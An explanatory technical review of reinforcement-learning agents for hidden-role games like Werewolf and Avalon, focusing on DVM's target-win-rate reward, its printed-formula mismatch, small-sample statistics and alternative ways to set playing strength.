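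A follow-up in Avalon supports the credit-assignment explanation. Zhang and colleagues kept the reward for winning but gave the trained player the same role in every game. Players trained as Merlin, an ordinary good player or an ordinary evil player did not improve steadily, but the player trained as the Assassin did. Much of the Assassin's reward depends on one decision, naming Merlin at the end. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable answers for most of the game and saved its effort for the final guess.

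### Rewards for reading roles and moving votes

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded two skills separately. *Social reading* means working out hidden roles from what players say and do, and *social influence* means changing what other players decide.

Reading was the easier skill to train. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved from 55% to 78% at telling good players from evil ones in Avalon transcripts, and from 46% to 65% at identifying the werewolves in Werewolf. Four other models also improved at the Werewolf task. The paper describes DeepSeek-7B's Avalon result as a placeholder until a stable run is complete, but this does not affect the other models' results or the later full-game results.

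Training models to influence other players had less predictable results. In One Night Werewolf, the trained model played the Minion, who knows the werewolf and tries to turn the vote against someone else. The share of other players' votes that went to the Minion's chosen target rose by 29% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2% for Qwen3-4B. Training worked more evenly across models in an Avalon task where the other players voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained model's message. Because the program recorded both votes, it could separate the effect of the message from how the players would have voted anyway.

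Persuasion can backfire if the speaker suspects the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues showed this without any training, by changing the instructions given to Qwen3-4B as it played for the village in Werewolf. Its side normally won 21% of games. Instructing it to plan how to influence the others lowered this to 12%. Adding an instruction to keep track of who was probably a werewolf raised it to 34%.

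For full games, Zhang and colleagues combined the two skills in one reward:

reward = a × reading + b × influence + c × other useful events − d × formatting errors − e × illegal leaks of secret information

The letters are weights. The reading score for Werewolf is the F1 score, which balances the share of named suspects who are werewolves against the share of werewolves who are named. In a game with three werewolves, an agent that names three suspects and is right about two scores 0.67. For the village, the influence score measures whether other players follow the agent in voting out a werewolf. The other useful events include removing an opponent or protecting a teammate, but there is no reward for winning the game.

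The training program plays a group of comparable games, compares each game's score with the group's average, and makes the decisions in above-average games more likely. Good and bad decisions within a game still get the same score, so the credit-assignment problem remains. The method does reduce noise, because the score combines many events instead of depending on a single win or loss.

In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to between 95% and 100%, and in the six-player version it rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In Avalon, the trained side's win rate rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the nine-player village in 100 games against each of nine models it had not faced in training. It won 96% of games against Qwen3-4B, at least 90% against four others, and 72% against Kimi-K2.5, the hardest opponent.

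These very high ceilings apply to a whole team. One trained policy controlled all six village players in both training and testing, and copies of a policy can learn to trust and follow one another. A single trained villager might do much worse among players it hadn't trained with. The results also provide little evidence about werewolves, because the nine-player experiments trained only the village. None of the nine opposing models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

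The team set-up also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because the runs that rewarded only winning trained one player, while the later runs trained a whole side. Zhang and colleagues mention that winning was an unstable reward in preliminary whole-side runs too, but they give no figures. They describe the win rate as a separate test of what the agents learned, but it is closely tied to the reward, because voting out werewolves raises the score and voting out all of them wins the game.

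Evaluators who did not know which version had played also preferred the trained village. On a five-point scale, its average score for strategic correctness rose from 1.21 before training to 2.38 after. Its score for human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, but this difference was not statistically significant.

It is unclear whether all these evaluators were human. The paper attributes all 178 ratings to invited human participants, but it also describes a "scalable evaluator". It repeats the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus was the opponent, because of an overlap with that evaluator. This suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings, and possibly most, since the "scalable" part covers 148 of them (74 pairs of games). The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would seem to people.

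### Aiming at a target with a noisy signal

If winning is too noisy a signal to maximize reliably, it is an even worse signal for reaching a target win rate. Every win at least counts in favour of what the agent did when the goal is to win as often as possible, but if the goal is to win 40% of games, a single win could come from an agent that is too strong, too weak or exactly right.

The training program therefore has to estimate the win rate from a batch of games to decide which way to adjust the agent. Small batches often give inaccurate estimates. An agent with a true win rate of 50% will win 12 or fewer out of 30 games nearly one time in five, and the program would then not weaken it. Batches of 400 games reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, but 200 updates would then take 80,000 games. Even an accurate estimate does not show which decisions should get worse.

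A separate decision step would make this more practical. A small network takes less compute to train than a language model, and a network like the Thinker can play its training games without a language model. The successful designs that reward winning heavily also narrow the options before choosing one. Xu and colleagues' agent narrows them to three suggestions, and latent-space policy optimization narrows them to a few kinds of speech.

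It may be better still to keep the target win rate out of the training reward. A designer could train the strongest possible player with rewards for individual decisions, then weaken it with one setting, such as how often it takes its second choice. The designer could then run a few hundred games at each of several settings to find the one that gives a 40% win rate. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that game results are often more useful for testing a finished policy than as the only signal for training it. DVM, however, puts the target win rate into the reward.

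## A reward that aims at a chosen win rate

After each training game, DVM looks up how often human players won after making the same sequence of decisions, and compares that figure with the target win rate. The agent therefore gets usable feedback from a single game, whether it won or lost, and DVM does not need to estimate the agent's win rate from batches of its own games.

### One decision in three steps

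Suppose a DVM agent with a target win rate of 40% plays as player 1 in the invented game from the first section. Player 8, a werewolf, has just claimed to be the seer and accused player 3. Player 1, an ordinary villager, speaks next.

The Predictor guesses the other players' roles from what has happened so far. The Decider chooses an action based on the state of the game, these guesses and the target win rate. For example, if the Predictor correctly suspects player 8, the Decider would plan to vote for player 8 when the target is very high, but at 40% it may choose player 3 instead. The Discussor then writes a speech supporting that choice.

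| Component | Receives | Produces | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The game so far | A guess at each player's role | Human games, then DPO in self-play |
| Decider | The state of the game, the guesses and the target | A vote or a night action | Human games, then PPO in self-play |
| Discussor | The chosen action and the game so far | A speech | None |

The program has to turn an event, such as player 8's accusation, into numbers before a network can use it. DVM splits each event into a subject, a verb and an object. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of encoding in more detail for an agent that plays One Night Werewolf. A language model reduces each speech to short records such as "player 8, accuses of being a werewolf, player 3". The seven possible verbs are "support", "suspect" and an accusation for each of the game's five roles. Each part of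 the record has its own list of learned numbers, and the network adds the lists together. The encoding preserves who accused whom, but not the reasons they gave.

### The human games

The Predictor and the Decider both start from FanLang-9, the collection of human games that Wu and colleagues made to train the Thinker. Wu's team recorded about 18,800 nine-player games, roughly 7,000 hours of play, by joining as spectators on the Fanlang platform. The collection contains 260,000 speeches, averaging about 90 seconds each. Speech-recognition software converted the speeches into text and, after extra training on Werewolf vocabulary, got 3.7% of the characters wrong. Zhang and colleagues use 18,000 of the games for DVM.

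The village won 49.3% of games and the werewolves won 50.7%. Since everyone on a side wins or loses together, every village role, from the seer to the ordinary villagers, also had an average win rate of 49.3%.

The players were imperfect. Villagers, witches and hunters voted for a werewolf only about half the time, and werewolves voted for a partner 15.7% of the time, usually to look innocent. This imperfect play is useful for training an adjustable agent, because imitating it exposes the agent to both weak and strong play.

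Training then moves to self-play, where DPO corrects the Predictor's guesses and PPO updates the Decider according to the rewards it collects.

### Scoring a whole chain of decisions

One of those rewards depends on the agent's decision chain, meaning all the decisions it made in a game, in order. A seer's chain might be: check a werewolf, vote for that werewolf, check a villager, vote for a second werewolf. The program finds human players who made the same chain and calculates the reward:

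cr = α × (WR − 0.5)

Here cr is the chain reward, WR is the share of those human games that the player's side won, and α is a constant that sets the size of the reward. If human players with this chain won 62% of their games, the agent earns 0.12α. If they won 35%, it loses 0.15α. (Both win rates are invented.)

This version trains an agent to win as often as possible, and it reduces the credit-assignment problem because averaging over many human games removes much of the effect of what the player could not control. For example, if the werewolves win the invented game, the seer is not penalized in the chain reward if human seers who made the same decisions usually won.

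However, the good and bad decisions within a chain still get the same score.

A chain's win rate can also reflect the result of the game more than how well the player played. If a villager votes for a werewolf on three consecutive days, the village has probably voted out all three werewolves, so players with that chain win nearly every time. For such chains, the reward is close to a reward for winning.

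Subtracting 0.5 suits FanLang-9 because the sides were evenly matched, but it would mislead the agent in a less balanced game. Under Game Arena's standard rules, where the village won 73% of games, the average village chain would earn 0.23α for being on the stronger side, and the average werewolf chain would lose the same amount.

### Adding the target

To make the agent aim for a chosen win rate, Zhang and colleagues reward chains for being close to the target instead of for being above 50%. The formula starts from the squared difference between the chain's win rate and the target, here written w:

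d = (WR − w)²

It then compares d with a tolerance, ε. The agent receives a positive reward if d is below ε and a penalty if d is above ε. Two further constants, k and s, affect the size of the reward or penalty.

A chain that human players almost always won with, or almost always lost with, is now a bad one for an agent with a 40% target.

This favours a particular way of reaching 40%. An agent could alternate between chains that win 20% of the time and chains that win 60% of the time, and its average would be exactly right. But every one of those chains misses the target by 20 points. In general, the average squared miss has two parts:

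average of d = (average WR − w)² + variance of WR

The second part is zero only if every chain has the same win rate. The reward therefore encourages the agent to play at about the same level in every game, rather than playing brilliantly in some and throwing others away. Consistent play is more useful to someone practising against a weakened agent. A reward based only on the overall win rate would be the same for both kinds of play.

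### A mismatch in the printed formula

The paper's formula compares a squared difference with a tolerance that has not been squared. Squaring a number below one makes it smaller, so the formula allows larger misses than the tolerance suggests. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the agent can miss its target win rate by about 32 percentage points (the square root of 0.1), rather than the 10 a reader would expect.

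| Distance between the chain's win rate and the target | d | As printed | Using the plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | Reward | Reward |
| 20 points | 0.04 | Reward | Penalty |
| 30 points | 0.09 | Reward | Penalty |
| 35 points | 0.1225 | Penalty | Penalty |

With illustrative constants k = 0.1 and s = 1, missing the target win rate by 5 percentage points earns a reward of about +0.073, and missing it by 20 points still earns about +0.019. (This calculation is not from Zhang and colleagues.) An agent with a 40% target would earn a positive reward for any chain that won between about 8% and 72% of human games, which contradicts the aim of holding the agent to a specific win rate.

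The factors that scale the reward were probably meant to use the plain difference, |WR − w|. That would put the limit at 10 points, and with the same constants the agent would receive a penalty of about 0.032 for a 20-point miss. Setting ε to 0.01 would also put the limit at 10 points without changing the formula.

The error may matter less than it seems, because PPO compares the result of each decision with the expected result. If an agent usually earns 0.073, PPO will discourage decisions that earn 0.019, even though that reward is positive. The agent still maximizes this reward by getting as close to the target as it can. But the incentive may be too weak relative to any other rewards the agent receives.

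The training program may also have been correct, with the error only in the printed formula. The paper links to the dataset but not to any code, and the preprint has had only one version, from January 2025. Anyone reproducing DVM will have to choose a version of the formula and report which one they used.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, use a similar reward without this problem. They train one language model to invent tasks for another, and they want the second model to succeed at about half of them. The reward for the model that invents tasks is

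exp(−β × (p − w)²)

where p is the share of tasks in a batch that the other model solved, w is the target of 0.5, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from the target. The reward uses the squared difference, but the separate tolerance of 0.1 applies to the plain difference between p and w. Batches that miss by more than 10 points do not count when the program updates the task-inventing model.

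### Winning like a human is not winning as often as a human

Guo and colleagues base their reward on how often the model in training succeeds. DVM's reward instead uses the win rate of human players who made the same decisions against other humans, and it doesn't include the agent's own win rate.

The two rates can be far apart. Wu and colleagues ran three sets of about 600 games in which language-model agents filled all nine seats. The rules were the same as in FanLang-9, but the werewolves won 53% to 81% of their games, depending on the model and its opponents, compared with 51% for human werewolves. In one set, GPT-4 agents were so cautious about identifying werewolves that all three types of agent won more than 70% of their games on the werewolf side. A werewolf that made average human decisions against those villagers would get a chain score of about 51%, but would probably win far more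 often.

The agent's speech also affects the result. Suppose two werewolves make the same night kills and the same votes, but the second accidentally reveals who its partners are. Their chains are identical, so they receive the same chain reward, even though the second will lose much more often.

An agent told to win 40% of its games might actually win 55%. If a higher target always leads to more wins, a designer can correct for this after training by running test games to find which target produces the desired win rate. Each set of opponents would need a new correction.

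Putting the agent's measured win rate into the reward would be more direct. If the goal is to minimize (p − w)², where p is now the agent's own win rate and w is the target, calculus gives a reward of 2 × (w − p) for each win. An agent with a 40% target and a 50% win rate would get a reward of −0.2 for each win and 0 for each loss. Once its win rate fell below 40%, wins would earn a positive reward again.

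The drawback is noise. Guo and colleagues prove that their reward will eventually rank tasks correctly by how close they are to the target, and they bound the chance of a mistake. By their formula, ranking a task 5 points from the target above one 20 points away with 95% certainty takes about 880 attempts at each task. Far fewer would usually be enough because the formula is conservative, but a game of Werewolf takes much longer than most single tasks. DVM doesn't need these repeated games because it uses the human record. It might work best to combine the two, using human chains to guide most of the training and the agent's own results to correct the overall level near the end.

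### Most long chains are rare

A chain's win rate is more reliable when it is based on more human games. The number of possible chains grows very quickly with the length of the game.

The seer is the clearest example. Checking player 5 is no better in itself than checking player 6, so a chain has to record something about the players the seer checks and votes for. If it records their roles, each check or vote can target a werewolf, a villager, the witch or the hunter. With four possibilities per decision, there are 256 possible chains over two nights and two days (four decisions) and 4,096 over three nights and three days (six decisions).

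In a sample of 100 FanLang-9 games, Wu and colleagues counted 76 seer checks on the second night and 22 from the third night onwards. If the whole collection is similar, about 14,300 games include a second check and at most about 4,100 include a third. The collection would then contain about 56 games for the average two-night chain and at most about one for the average three-night chain.

With 56 games, the margin of error is about 13 points. A chain that really wins 40% of the time would appear to miss a 40% target by more than 10 points about one time in eight. With a single game, the recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%, so the chain always seems far from the target, and the agent would be punished for how one human game ended. If no human player ever made the chain, there is no win rate to look up.

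These are averages, and human play is much less evenly spread. For example, witches nearly always save the werewolves' first victim, so most witches' chains begin the same way. Common chains will appear in many more games than average, and unusual ones in fewer.

The problem is also smaller for the three ordinary villagers in each game, who only vote. If each vote has four possible targets, a series of three votes has only 64 possible chains. Most chains are also short. The same 100 games contained 2,376 decisions, or about 2.6 per player, and only 15% of them came on the third day or later.

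A designer could get more games per chain by recording less about each decision. If the record showed only whether each target was a werewolf, a seer's six decisions would produce 64 possible chains, with about 65 games for each. But a vote for the witch would then count the same as a vote for an ordinary villager, although losing the witch usually hurts the village more. The designer could instead train a network to estimate any chain's win rate from similar chains. This would work even for a chain that no human player had made, but the network's errors would be harder to spot than an empty entry in a table.

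An agent that aims for an extreme win rate, such as 10% or 90%, has to look among rare chains, whose recorded win rates are the least reliable. This is less of a problem for a target of 50%, because plenty of common chains have win rates near it.

### Rewards for good moves work against a low target

The Decider also receives step rewards for individual decisions. These help it learn faster, but they usually reward good play. For example, the Thinker's villagers gain two points for a correct vote and lose two for voting against their own side. A witch gains two points for poisoning a werewolf and loses four for poisoning another member of the village.

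If DVM's step rewards are similar, an agent with a low target has conflicting incentives. The chain reward favors winning 30% of the games in a chain, while the step rewards favor voting correctly every time. The result depends on the relative sizes of the rewards. On the Thinker's scale, switching from a bad vote to a good one adds four points. With the printed formula and the illustrative constants used above, narrowing the gap between the actual and target win rates from 20 percentage points to 5 adds only 0.054. Step rewards that large would leave the target with almost no influence. Even with better-balanced rewards, agents with low targets would tend to win too often, while agents with high targets would hardly be affected.

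Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied the general problem since 1999, when Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that adding rewards to a task can change which policy is best. They also found a type of reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation a score, Φ. The reward for moving from one situation to the next is

F = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

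where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less, or equals 1 if there is no discount.

Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is two points for each werewolf the village has voted out. The village earns two points when it removes the first werewolf and two more when it removes the second. When the game ends, Φ returns to zero and the village loses all four points. The step rewards always add up to zero over a whole game, so they give the agent immediate feedback on each vote without changing its total reward. A flat bonus for correct votes would increase the total, because the agent keeps those points.

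Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the original guarantee covers a Φ that stays fixed during training, and that common techniques, such as rescaling rewards, can affect whether the guarantee holds. A simpler solution is to phase out the step rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that gradually reduces the extra rewards, so only the original task matters by the end of training. For DVM, step rewards would first teach the agent the game, and the chain reward would then set its level.

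### The target barely reaches the agent's speech

The Discussor is not trained and is not given the target win rate. The Decider chooses the action that the Discussor's speech supports, so the target can change what the Discussor argues for but not how well it argues.

In the example above, the Decider chose to vote against player 3, an innocent villager. A Discussor built on a capable language model will make a persuasive case for that vote, while a human beginner would probably make a confused one. The persuasive speech could do more damage than the agent's own vote because it may win over several other players, and the agent could then fall well below its target win rate. Persuasion backfired in a similar way for Qwen3-4B when it tried to influence the village without tracking who was probably a werewolf.

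For a werewolf, the effect is likely to be the opposite. A low target may lead it to choose poor victims at night, but it will still lie just as fluently. Since werewolves depend heavily on talking their way out of suspicion, this could keep their win rate well above the target.

An action also gives the Discussor very little guidance. Wu and colleagues tested this with a design based on Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy and uses planned actions to control what its language model writes. In the Werewolf version, the network passed on only the speaker's next action for each speech. That agent won 34.4% of its games, compared with 53.5% for the full Thinker. The gap was widest for werewolves, at 47.9% against 75.2%. The simpler design also lost information when listening to other players, so weaker speeches do not explain the whole gap.

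A player who has decided how to vote still has to choose what to say. A werewolf who plans to vote for player 3 could claim to be the seer, agree quietly with player 8, or pretend to be undecided until the last moment. These options differ greatly in difficulty and in how suspicious they look.

An adjustable agent could instead plan its speeches as well as its actions. In *MultiMind*, Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict how strongly each player suspects every other player of being a werewolf. Before the agent speaks, a search program tries combinations of up to three claims, such as supporting one player and accusing another. After 500 rounds, the program picks the combination that should attract the least suspicion, and a language model puts it into words.

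*MultiMind* has no target win rate and always searches for the speech that its network predicts will attract the least suspicion. The same search could instead pick a speech predicted to attract moderate suspicion. A werewolf with a low target win rate would then tell weaker lies as well as choose worse victims. The designer would still have to find out how much suspicion corresponds to a given win rate, which depends on how closely the other players listen.

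## How closely DVM's agents hit their targets

The agent won more often when Zhang and colleagues raised DVM's target win rate, but it still fell short of its targets. Thirty games per target are too few to measure by how much.

### The control test

DVM played on the village side against Wu and colleagues' agent, Thinker, for 30 games at each of several target win rates. Its win rate rose with the target but didn't match it, and the gap was smaller at low targets. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary language-model agents the target in their prompts, and those agents won about equally often whatever the target was.

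Zhang and colleagues graph these results but do not list the win rates. They give numbers only for a target of 100%, which they used to compare DVM with Thinker at full strength. With that target, DVM won 63.3% of games as the ordinary villagers and 53.3% in the village's special roles, so it missed by about 37 and 47 percentage points.

DVM can't be expected to win every game, so these misses mostly reflect the limit on its win rate. If that limit is around 60% against Thinker, an agent with a target of 80% will miss by about 20 points even if DVM hits every target below the limit exactly. The limit alone could explain why DVM came closer to its low targets.

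An agent can come close to its target without controlling its win rate. For example, an agent that ignores its target and always wins 35% of its games will be within 5 points of a target of 30% or 40%. DVM's win rate changed with the target while the prompted agents' win rates did not, which is better evidence of control than a small miss.

### Why the prompted agents may have stayed flat

The prompted agents had a hard task because a model that plays one game at a time has no record of how often it wins, and so has no basis for adjusting how well it plays. It also has to work out which mistakes would bring its win rate to the target.

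Their maximum win rates may also have been low. An agent that wins only a quarter of its games when it tries its best cannot reach any target above 25%, so its results will look flat over most of the range. A fairer test would have used only targets below each agent's maximum.

The baseline models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also long out of date. DVM's training worked better than prompting those models, but a current model might follow a prompted target much more closely.

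### What 30 games per target can show

If DVM won 12 of its 30 games at a target of 40%, its observed win rate would match the target exactly, but the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 58%. The agent's true win rate could therefore be well above or below the target.

Neighbouring targets are even harder to tell apart. If an agent's true win rate is 40% at one setting and 50% at the next, the win rates measured over 30 games at each will be in the wrong order nearly one time in five. With that many games, the difference between two settings must be about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant.

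A rise across the whole range is easier to detect. If an agent's true win rates at five targets were 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, a statistical test for a trend across all 150 games would find the rise about 95% of the time, even though many of the individual measured rates would be far from the true ones. Mittal took a similar approach with the Jester experiments, which had only ten games per condition. Several of the individual intervals were more than 40 points wide, so Mittal based the conclusions on patterns that recurred across conditions.

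The control test is therefore reasonable evidence that the target affects how often DVM wins, but poor evidence of how closely it hits its targets, which depends on the individual points.

Small samples are common in this field. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) also used 30 matches for each of its eight settings, but it only compared strategies and did not have to check whether an agent hit a target.

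### Full-strength play

The comparison at a target of 100% tests whether DVM is a strong player to begin with. These win counts correspond to the percentages in the paper, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the counts using Wilson's method.

| Seats | DVM's wins in 30 games | 95% interval | Thinker's wins in 30 games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 20 (66.6%) | 49–81% | 19 (63.3%) | 46–78% |
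| Ordinary villagers | 19 (63.3%) | 46–78% | 11 (36.6%) | 22–54% |
| Other village roles | 16 (53.3%) | 36–70% | 11 (36.6%) | 22–54% |

DVM won one more game than Thinker when playing as werewolves, which is no evidence of a difference. It won five more when playing the village's special roles, but a gap of that size would often arise by chance.

The result for ordinary villagers is stronger but still borderline. Two equally good agents would differ by eight or more wins about 4% to 7% of the time, depending on the statistical test.

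Thinker's three results seem to come from a single set of 30 games in which it played against itself, since its 19 wins as the werewolves and 11 as the village add up to 30. The village roles would then have identical win rates. DVM's two village results differ, so they must come from separate games. Combined, they give DVM 35 wins in 60 games (58%), compared with Thinker's 11 in 30 (37%). If Thinker's figures do come from one set of games, a gap this large between two equal agents would occur about one time in twenty.

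Other evidence makes it more believable that DVM's village is strong. In Wu and colleagues' three sets of games under the same rules, the village won only 19% to 47% of games. DVM also faced Wu and colleagues' werewolf model, which they had trained for five times as many rounds as their separate village model because convincing werewolf speeches were harder to learn.

Thinker's village won 37% of its games, so an adjustable version of it could not have reached a target of 50%, though DVM's village probably could.

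### Figures that do not add up

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which test an agent with one of its parts removed or changed. Some of the win rates they report for these versions, including 63.6% and 46.0%, are impossible in 30 games. Each game is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the nearest possible rates are 63.3% and 46.7%. A win rate of 46.0% requires at least 50 games.

The paper does not explain the 46.0% and 63.6% figures. They may come from a different number of games or be typing errors. The paper truncates decimals instead of rounding them, so 14 wins in 30 games would appear as 46.6%, one digit away from 46.0%. The 63.6% figure is one digit away from both 63.3% (19 wins) and 66.6% (20 wins).

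The ablations cannot establish how much each part of DVM contributes to its strength. With 30 games on each side, even a gap as wide as 63.6% versus 46.0% could easily be due to chance, so correcting the digits would not make the ablations much more informative.

There is another puzzle in the test of how well agents identify werewolves. An agent names three suspects, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of them is a werewolf. Random guessing scores 74.8% and GPT-4 scores 80.5%. But a villager knows that they are not a werewolf themselves, so they would choose three suspects from the other eight players. The chance that all three are innocent is

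(5/8) × (4/7) × (3/6) = 0.18

so random guessing should find at least one werewolf 82% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4 did slightly worse than chance.

The random guesser probably chose from all nine players, including itself. It would then have a 76% chance of finding at least one werewolf, a 23% chance of finding at least two, and a 1% chance of finding all three. The table's figures for random guessing fit this pattern. Whether GPT-4 beat chance depends on whether it could also name any of the nine, which is unclear from the paper. Either way, GPT-4 was close to guessing by this measure, so DVM's Predictor needed to do only a little better than chance to beat it.

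### One opponent and one side

Thinker was DVM's only opponent, and both agents learned from the same collection of human games. That probably helped DVM hit its targets, because its reward relies on win rates from that collection, which are more likely to hold against an opponent trained to imitate the same players.

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first and last authors as DVM, shows how much an unchanged agent's win rate can depend on its opponent. It tested several agents in seven-player Werewolf, including Qwen2.5-72B with ReAct, a simple method that prompts a model to reason before it acts. This agent played 50 games on each side against each of three opponents that also used ReAct.

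| Opponent's model | Wins as the village | Wins as the werewolves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24% | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 70% | 44% |

The highest and lowest averages differ by 18 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Zhang and colleagues have not shown that DVM's target still has any effect against a different opponent.

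The control test also covers only the village. The only published result for DVM's werewolves is at the 100% target, so there is no evidence that they can lower their win rate on request. This omission is important for both practice games and tests of lie detectors.

Control over one side may not carry over to the other, because werewolves depend more on speech, which DVM's target barely affects.

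Speech matters to the village as well. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite an agent's speeches so that the next player to speak would be more likely to respond helpfully. The model did not choose votes or night actions. When every member of the village used it, the village's win rate rose from 18% to 52% over 50 matches. The werewolves gained less, from 80% to 88%, but they had less room to improve.

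Changing speech alone can therefore shift a village's win rate by more than 30 points, so the Discussor's speeches could explain some of the gap between DVM's target and its results. Zhang and colleagues could check this by rerunning the control test with a weaker language model as the Discussor and keeping the same Decider.

### No replication by December 2026

No other group appears to have repeated the control test, and the DVM team has not published a larger version of it. Several later papers cite DVM, including *The Stackelberg Speaker*, *CaM-Wolf*, and Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of reinforcement fine-tuning. The first two return to making agents win as often as possible, and neither sets a target win rate or compares its agents with DVM.

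The closest later work on control in a hidden-role game is *Directing the Unscripted*, which adds a director to a game like Among Us with nine language-model players. The director can give the players instructions or change their surroundings, for example by causing a blackout. Its instructions made fast wins more common and conflict escalate sooner. This shows that a director outside the game can steer it, but this one aims for a level of dramatic tension, not a particular player's win rate.

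*Minibal* (2026) is closer in purpose, since its goal is for an agent to win and lose equally often against a range of opponents, but it works from the state of a game board and does not deal with hidden roles or conversation.

Two later papers from the same team used tests large enough that, if repeated with DVM, they would settle some of the open questions. *The Stackelberg Speaker* used 500 matches for each game it studied. If DVM played that many at a single target, the margin of error would be about 4 points instead of 18. Both papers also recruited 16 volunteers, who each played five games against a mixture of agents. Eighty such games with DVM would be enough to measure one setting against people to within about 11 points.

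Researchers replicating DVM could learn more from each game by examining decisions as well as results. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), which also uses nine-player Werewolf, treats the final win rate as a noisy signal and examines the course of each game instead. A replication of DVM could count how often the village votes for a werewolf at each target. If six villagers cast about two votes each, 30 games would produce around 360 votes. Votes in the same game influence one another, so they contain less information than 360 independent votes, but they would still help show whether a lower target makes play slightly worse in every game or much worse in only some.

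A full test of accuracy, measuring five targets on both sides to within 5 points, would still need about 4,000 games per opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran nearly eight times that many for Game Arena, so a well-funded group could run this many. The group would first have to rebuild DVM, though.

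## Other ways to set playing strength

A designer who only wants a particular win rate can get it by randomly choosing between a stronger and a weaker ordinary agent before each game, without DVM's collection of human games or its special reward. More complex methods are worth using if they also control how well the agent plays within each game.

### Mixing a strong player and a weak one

Suppose a strong agent wins 65% of its games against some group of opponents, and a weak agent wins 25%. If the program uses the strong agent in a share p of games, the overall win rate is

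p × 65% + (1 − p) × 25%

For a target win rate of 50%, p is (50 − 25) / (65 − 25), or 62.5%. For a target of 40%, p is 37.5%. The mixture can reach any win rate between those of the two agents.

If the opponents don't adapt, the mixture's win rate will differ from the target only because of luck and errors in measuring the two agents' win rates. The designer has to measure those rates first, and 400 games with each agent would leave a margin of error of about 3.3 points in the mixture's expected win rate. If the opponents learn to recognise the strong agent and vote it out early, its win rate might fall to 55%, and the mixture would then win about 44% of games instead of 50%.

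A win rate alone does not define a skill level. Even when the mixture wins half its games, it plays none of them at medium strength. Someone practising against it faces an opponent that is too strong in five games out of eight and too weak in the other three.

The program could instead switch between the two agents at every decision. Individual games would then be closer to medium strength, but the formula would no longer hold, because one terrible vote can undo several good ones. The strong agent would also have to defend lies that the weak one told earlier in the game.

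### Making deliberate mistakes

Chess programs usually lower their playing strength by weakening each move. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has skill levels from 0 to 20. Below level 20, it finds several good moves, adds a random amount to each one's score, and plays the move with the highest total. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the random amounts get larger as the level falls. A small amount might change the ranking of two nearly equal moves, while a large one can make the program give away a piece.

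Stockfish's skill levels are unevenly spaced. VandeVondele's *Stockfish* (2019), the notes on a change to the program, puts level 11 about 143 Elo points above level 10, which implies that level 11 would score about 70% against level 10. In *Stockfish 10 x64 Level ELO's (WIP)*, a forum user who tested a slightly older version reported that level 20 beats level 19 about 99% of the time, which implies a gap of about 800 points.

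VandeVondele's change allowed finer steps by mixing neighbouring levels. At a setting of 10.4, the program plays at level 11 for 40% of the time and at level 10 for the rest. Two weeks later, the developers let users ask for an Elo rating, which the program converts into a fractional level. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) reports a test tournament in which settings of 2837 and 2745 produced measured ratings of 2792 and 2739, each with an error of about 50 points. Stockfish's levels are therefore fairly accurate relative to one another. The link to outside ratings is weaker, because two other programs were 200 points apart in this tournament but 300 points apart on the public list used to anchor the scale.

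A weakened engine is also a poor way to measure other players' strength. *CHSM8* (2026) rated chess models first by their games against Stockfish limited to 2000 Elo, and then by all 64,746 games in the study. One model, Matilda, fell from 3009 to 2674. Part of the reason is that a rating of 3009 corresponds to scoring 99.7% against a 2000-rated opponent, so a few losses would change it a lot. But the ratings of several other models that did well against the limited engine also fell.

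Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, weaken a Go program with a single number, z. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. It would normally play the move it visited most. Here, the chance of playing a move is proportional to its number of visits raised to the power z. If three moves have 60, 30 and 10 visits, the chances are:

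| z | 60 visits | 30 visits | 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −1 | 11% | 22% | 67% |

The program first discards moves with very few visits, so even a low z does not produce absurd play. Values of z from −2 to 2 cover about 800 Elo points. Making the program search less is harder to control, because strength collapses once the search gets too small, as *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* notes.

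Random mistakes do not make a program play like a human. *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* (Chen, Shih and Wu, 2025) compared Go programs with human players at eleven ranks. An unweakened search chose the same move as the human 50% of the time. Setting z for each rank added randomness and lowered the match to 43%, so the program played less like the weaker players it was supposed to resemble.

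A Werewolf agent could make random mistakes in its votes and night actions, but its speech is harder to weaken. Adding randomness to the choice of words would produce odd sentences before it produced weak arguments. Randomly choosing a worse plan for each speech would work better, but the other players remember what the agent said before. A werewolf that claimed to be the seer one day and an ordinary villager the next would contradict itself more obviously than a mediocre liar would, so the program would have to choose one flawed story and keep to it.

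### Using weaker models and saved checkpoints

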